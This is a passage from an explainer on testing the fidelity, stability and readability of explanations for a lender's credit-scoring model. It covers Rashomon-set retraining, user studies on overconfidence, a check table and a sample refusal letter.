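If the lender presents a reason as always true, a single real exception disproves it. The lender can then add a condition that excludes the exception or state how often the reason holds. If applicants who fit the reason get the same decision hardly more often than applicants overall, the lender should drop the reason.

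### Groups found again in new samples

To test the groups, the assessor draws several new samples, repeats the search for groups on each and counts how many cases stay grouped with the same cases. The assessor also compares the group explanations across samples, because an effect that changes from positive to negative matters, even though a slight shift in a group's boundary may not.

In the bike-rental test by Herbinger and colleagues, 4% of the disagreement remained with up to eight groups, with a standard deviation of only 0.7 percentage points over the five runs. Different groupings could give the same percentage, so similar scores don't show that the search found the same groups each time. If the groups change between runs, the lender should use fewer of them.

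Explanations can also be less stable for some people than for others. *GESD* (2026) proposes measuring this by making small random changes to people's data and comparing how much the explanations change in each demographic group. It first averages each person's SHAP and LIME values, although these are different quantities. Testing the methods separately would show which one is unstable.

### Retrained models

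Many models can be about equally accurate on the same data. Researchers call a group of such models a Rashomon set. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) discusses the resulting "crisis of justifiability". If one model refuses a loan and an equally accurate one would approve it, the applicant has grounds to question the decision.

Two models can make the same decision for different reasons. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) calls this decision-basis multiplicity and looks for it by comparing attributions between pairs of models that predict the same class for the same input. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, 76.8% of model pairs differed in this way, although a pair counted even if only one of its top three features differed. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models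 with nearly identical accuracy can give attributions of opposite sign to the same feature.

An assessor can't rule this out by checking that the models make similar predictions. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) warns that similar predictions don't reliably indicate similar explanations. In the lender's case, if home owners and nobody else pay property tax, as before, a retrained model could use the tax instead of home ownership and give every applicant exactly the same score. Its letters would then credit property tax instead of home ownership.

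The assessor retrains the model perhaps 20 times with different random settings and samples of the data, and keeps the versions that are about as accurate as the original. For each applicant, the assessor then counts how many versions change the decision, and how many of the rest give the same main reasons with the same signs.

A bad result doesn't make the original explanation unfaithful. The letter must still describe the model that made the decision, and an average over 20 models would describe none of them. But the lender should stop presenting the reason as a fact about borrowers in general. It can treat overlapping features, such as home ownership and property tax, as one feature. In a global report, it can show the range of a feature's effect across all the accurate models. If many decisions change, the lender should reconsider using the model for those applicants.

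Retraining can also make advice out of date. If the slope for private applicants rose from 3 to 3.3, a home owner would need growth below about 0.30. Someone who had reduced their growth to 0.32 on the lender's advice would be refused again.

### What readers learn about the model

Explanations can pass all five checks and still mislead their readers. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) asked 147 people, most of them without practical knowledge of AI, to act as private lenders. Participants saw 16 loan requests at a time, each with a predicted risk and colours showing the SHAP values. They could also load more requests and invent their own. They rated their understanding of the whole model from 1 to 7, then predicted its output for new cases.

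The 107 people who took part online rated their understanding at 4.33 on average before seeing any explanations and 4.75 afterwards. A rating of 4 meant they thought they knew the relative importance of the features. But they answered only 2.66 of 8 questions correctly, compared with 1.86 for random guessing. After seeing their results, they lowered their rating to 3.64. The 40 people who took part with a moderator did slightly better, with 2.85 correct answers. Over the whole study, 72% of the online group and 63% of the moderated group lowered their ratings.

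Answering the questions made no significant difference to people's ratings of their own understanding in either group. Ratings fell when people saw how many answers they had got wrong, and in the moderated group also when they had to write down how the model worked. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, inaccurately summarises the study as evidence that asking people to apply their understanding makes them less confident in it. Since everyone saw the same kind of explanation, the study can't show whether a global explanation would have prevented the overconfidence.

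Other experiments suggest that a global explanation alone isn't enough. In *Best of both worlds* (2021), which explained an image model, people were 69% accurate with no explanation, 65% with only a global one, and 82% with both global and local ones. These comparisons don't show how well local explanations would have worked alone.

Bo, Hao and Lim (2024) compared the levels directly in *Incremental XAI*. They showed 160 people global, group or local explanations of a model that predicted house prices, then asked them to predict its output for other houses without help. The average error was about $97,000 larger with global explanations than with the other kinds, for houses averaging about $590,000. For unusual houses, errors were about $105,000 smaller among people trained on group explanations than among those trained on local ones. One version of the group explanation gave the rule for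 typical houses and then only what changed for unusual ones. People who learned from it also answered faster than those who saw separate rules for each group.

These results may not apply to ordinary loan applicants, because another 336 people had failed the screening questions about how to read the explanations. Participants rated every kind of explanation as about equally helpful, even though their predictions differed so much. A lender that asked customers only whether its letters were helpful could easily choose the wrong kind.

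In *The Grammar of Interactive Explanatory Model Analysis* (Baniecki, Parzych and Biecek, 2020), 30 data science practitioners looked for wrong predictions of kidney injury. They always had global explanations, and their accuracy rose from 52% to 66% as the researchers added local ones. Part of the gain may come from extra time, since participants judged each patient three times. Of the 21 who commented on drawbacks, 15 warned that too many explanations could overload readers.

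None of these experiments gave the same people global, group and local explanations together. The evidence, including the MAME user study, supports adding a group explanation, but it doesn't support showing every reader all three. The lender can test its own letters by asking a few readers to predict the model's decisions for ten new applicants, then comparing their scores with how confident they were.

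### The lender's completed check

The table applies the five checks to explanations the lender might publish. The pass mark for the tree's fidelity is 95%.

| Check | Explanation | Result | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity, whole model | The small tree without home ownership | Matches 87% of decisions and hides a 26-point gap in approval rates | Fail |
| Fidelity, groups | One unit of growth adds 3 points for businesses and subtracts 3 for private applicants | Exact | Pass |
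| Fidelity, one decision | B would have got the loan with growth below a third of a unit | The model approves B at 0.3 | Pass |
| Adding up | B's contributions of −1.5, −1.5 and 1 | They sum to B's score of −2 | Pass |
| Same reference population | A report based on all applicants and a letter comparing applicant A, a business, only with other businesses | Applicant type ties for first in the report but gets 0 in the letter | Fail |
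| Counterexamples | "Your borrowing grew" | Half of the people who fit this get a loan, including A | Fail |
| Counterexamples | "You applied as a private person and your borrowing grew by more than a third of a unit" | None, and the formula rules them out | Pass |
| Groups found again | The split by applicant type | Leaves no disagreement in any sample | Pass |
| Retraining | Borrowing growth and applicant type as reasons | No other feature can replace them | Pass |
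| Retraining | Home ownership as a reason, if the lender also records property tax | The tax can replace it without changing any score | Fail |

The lender can correct all four failures by adding home ownership to the tree, recomputing A's letter with all applicants as the reference population, using the longer reason for B's refusal, and treating home ownership and property tax as one feature.

### What to tell someone when two levels conflict

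The lender should first find out whether the conflict is an error. If it is, the lender should correct the explanation before sending it. If the person has already received it, the lender should tell them which part was wrong and whether the decision still stands.

If both explanations are correct, the person needs the reason for their own decision first, followed by a short account of why the general statement doesn't describe their case. US rules require less. According to *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019), a credit refusal notice gives at most four specific reasons and must not leave out a principal one. Shanklin and colleagues add that the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. But B, who may have read in the lender's report that borrowing growth has no effect on average, would find "growth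 in borrowing" baffling without that explanation. A better letter would be:

> We refused your loan because you applied as a private person and your borrowing grew by more than a third of a unit. We stated in our public report that borrowing growth makes no difference on average, but that average combines businesses, whose scores rise with it, and private applicants, whose scores fall. Owning a home counted in your favour but did not change the decision. Our current model would have approved your loan if your borrowing had grown by less than a third of a unit and your other details had been the same. If our record of your borrowing is wrong, you can tell us and we will reassess your application.
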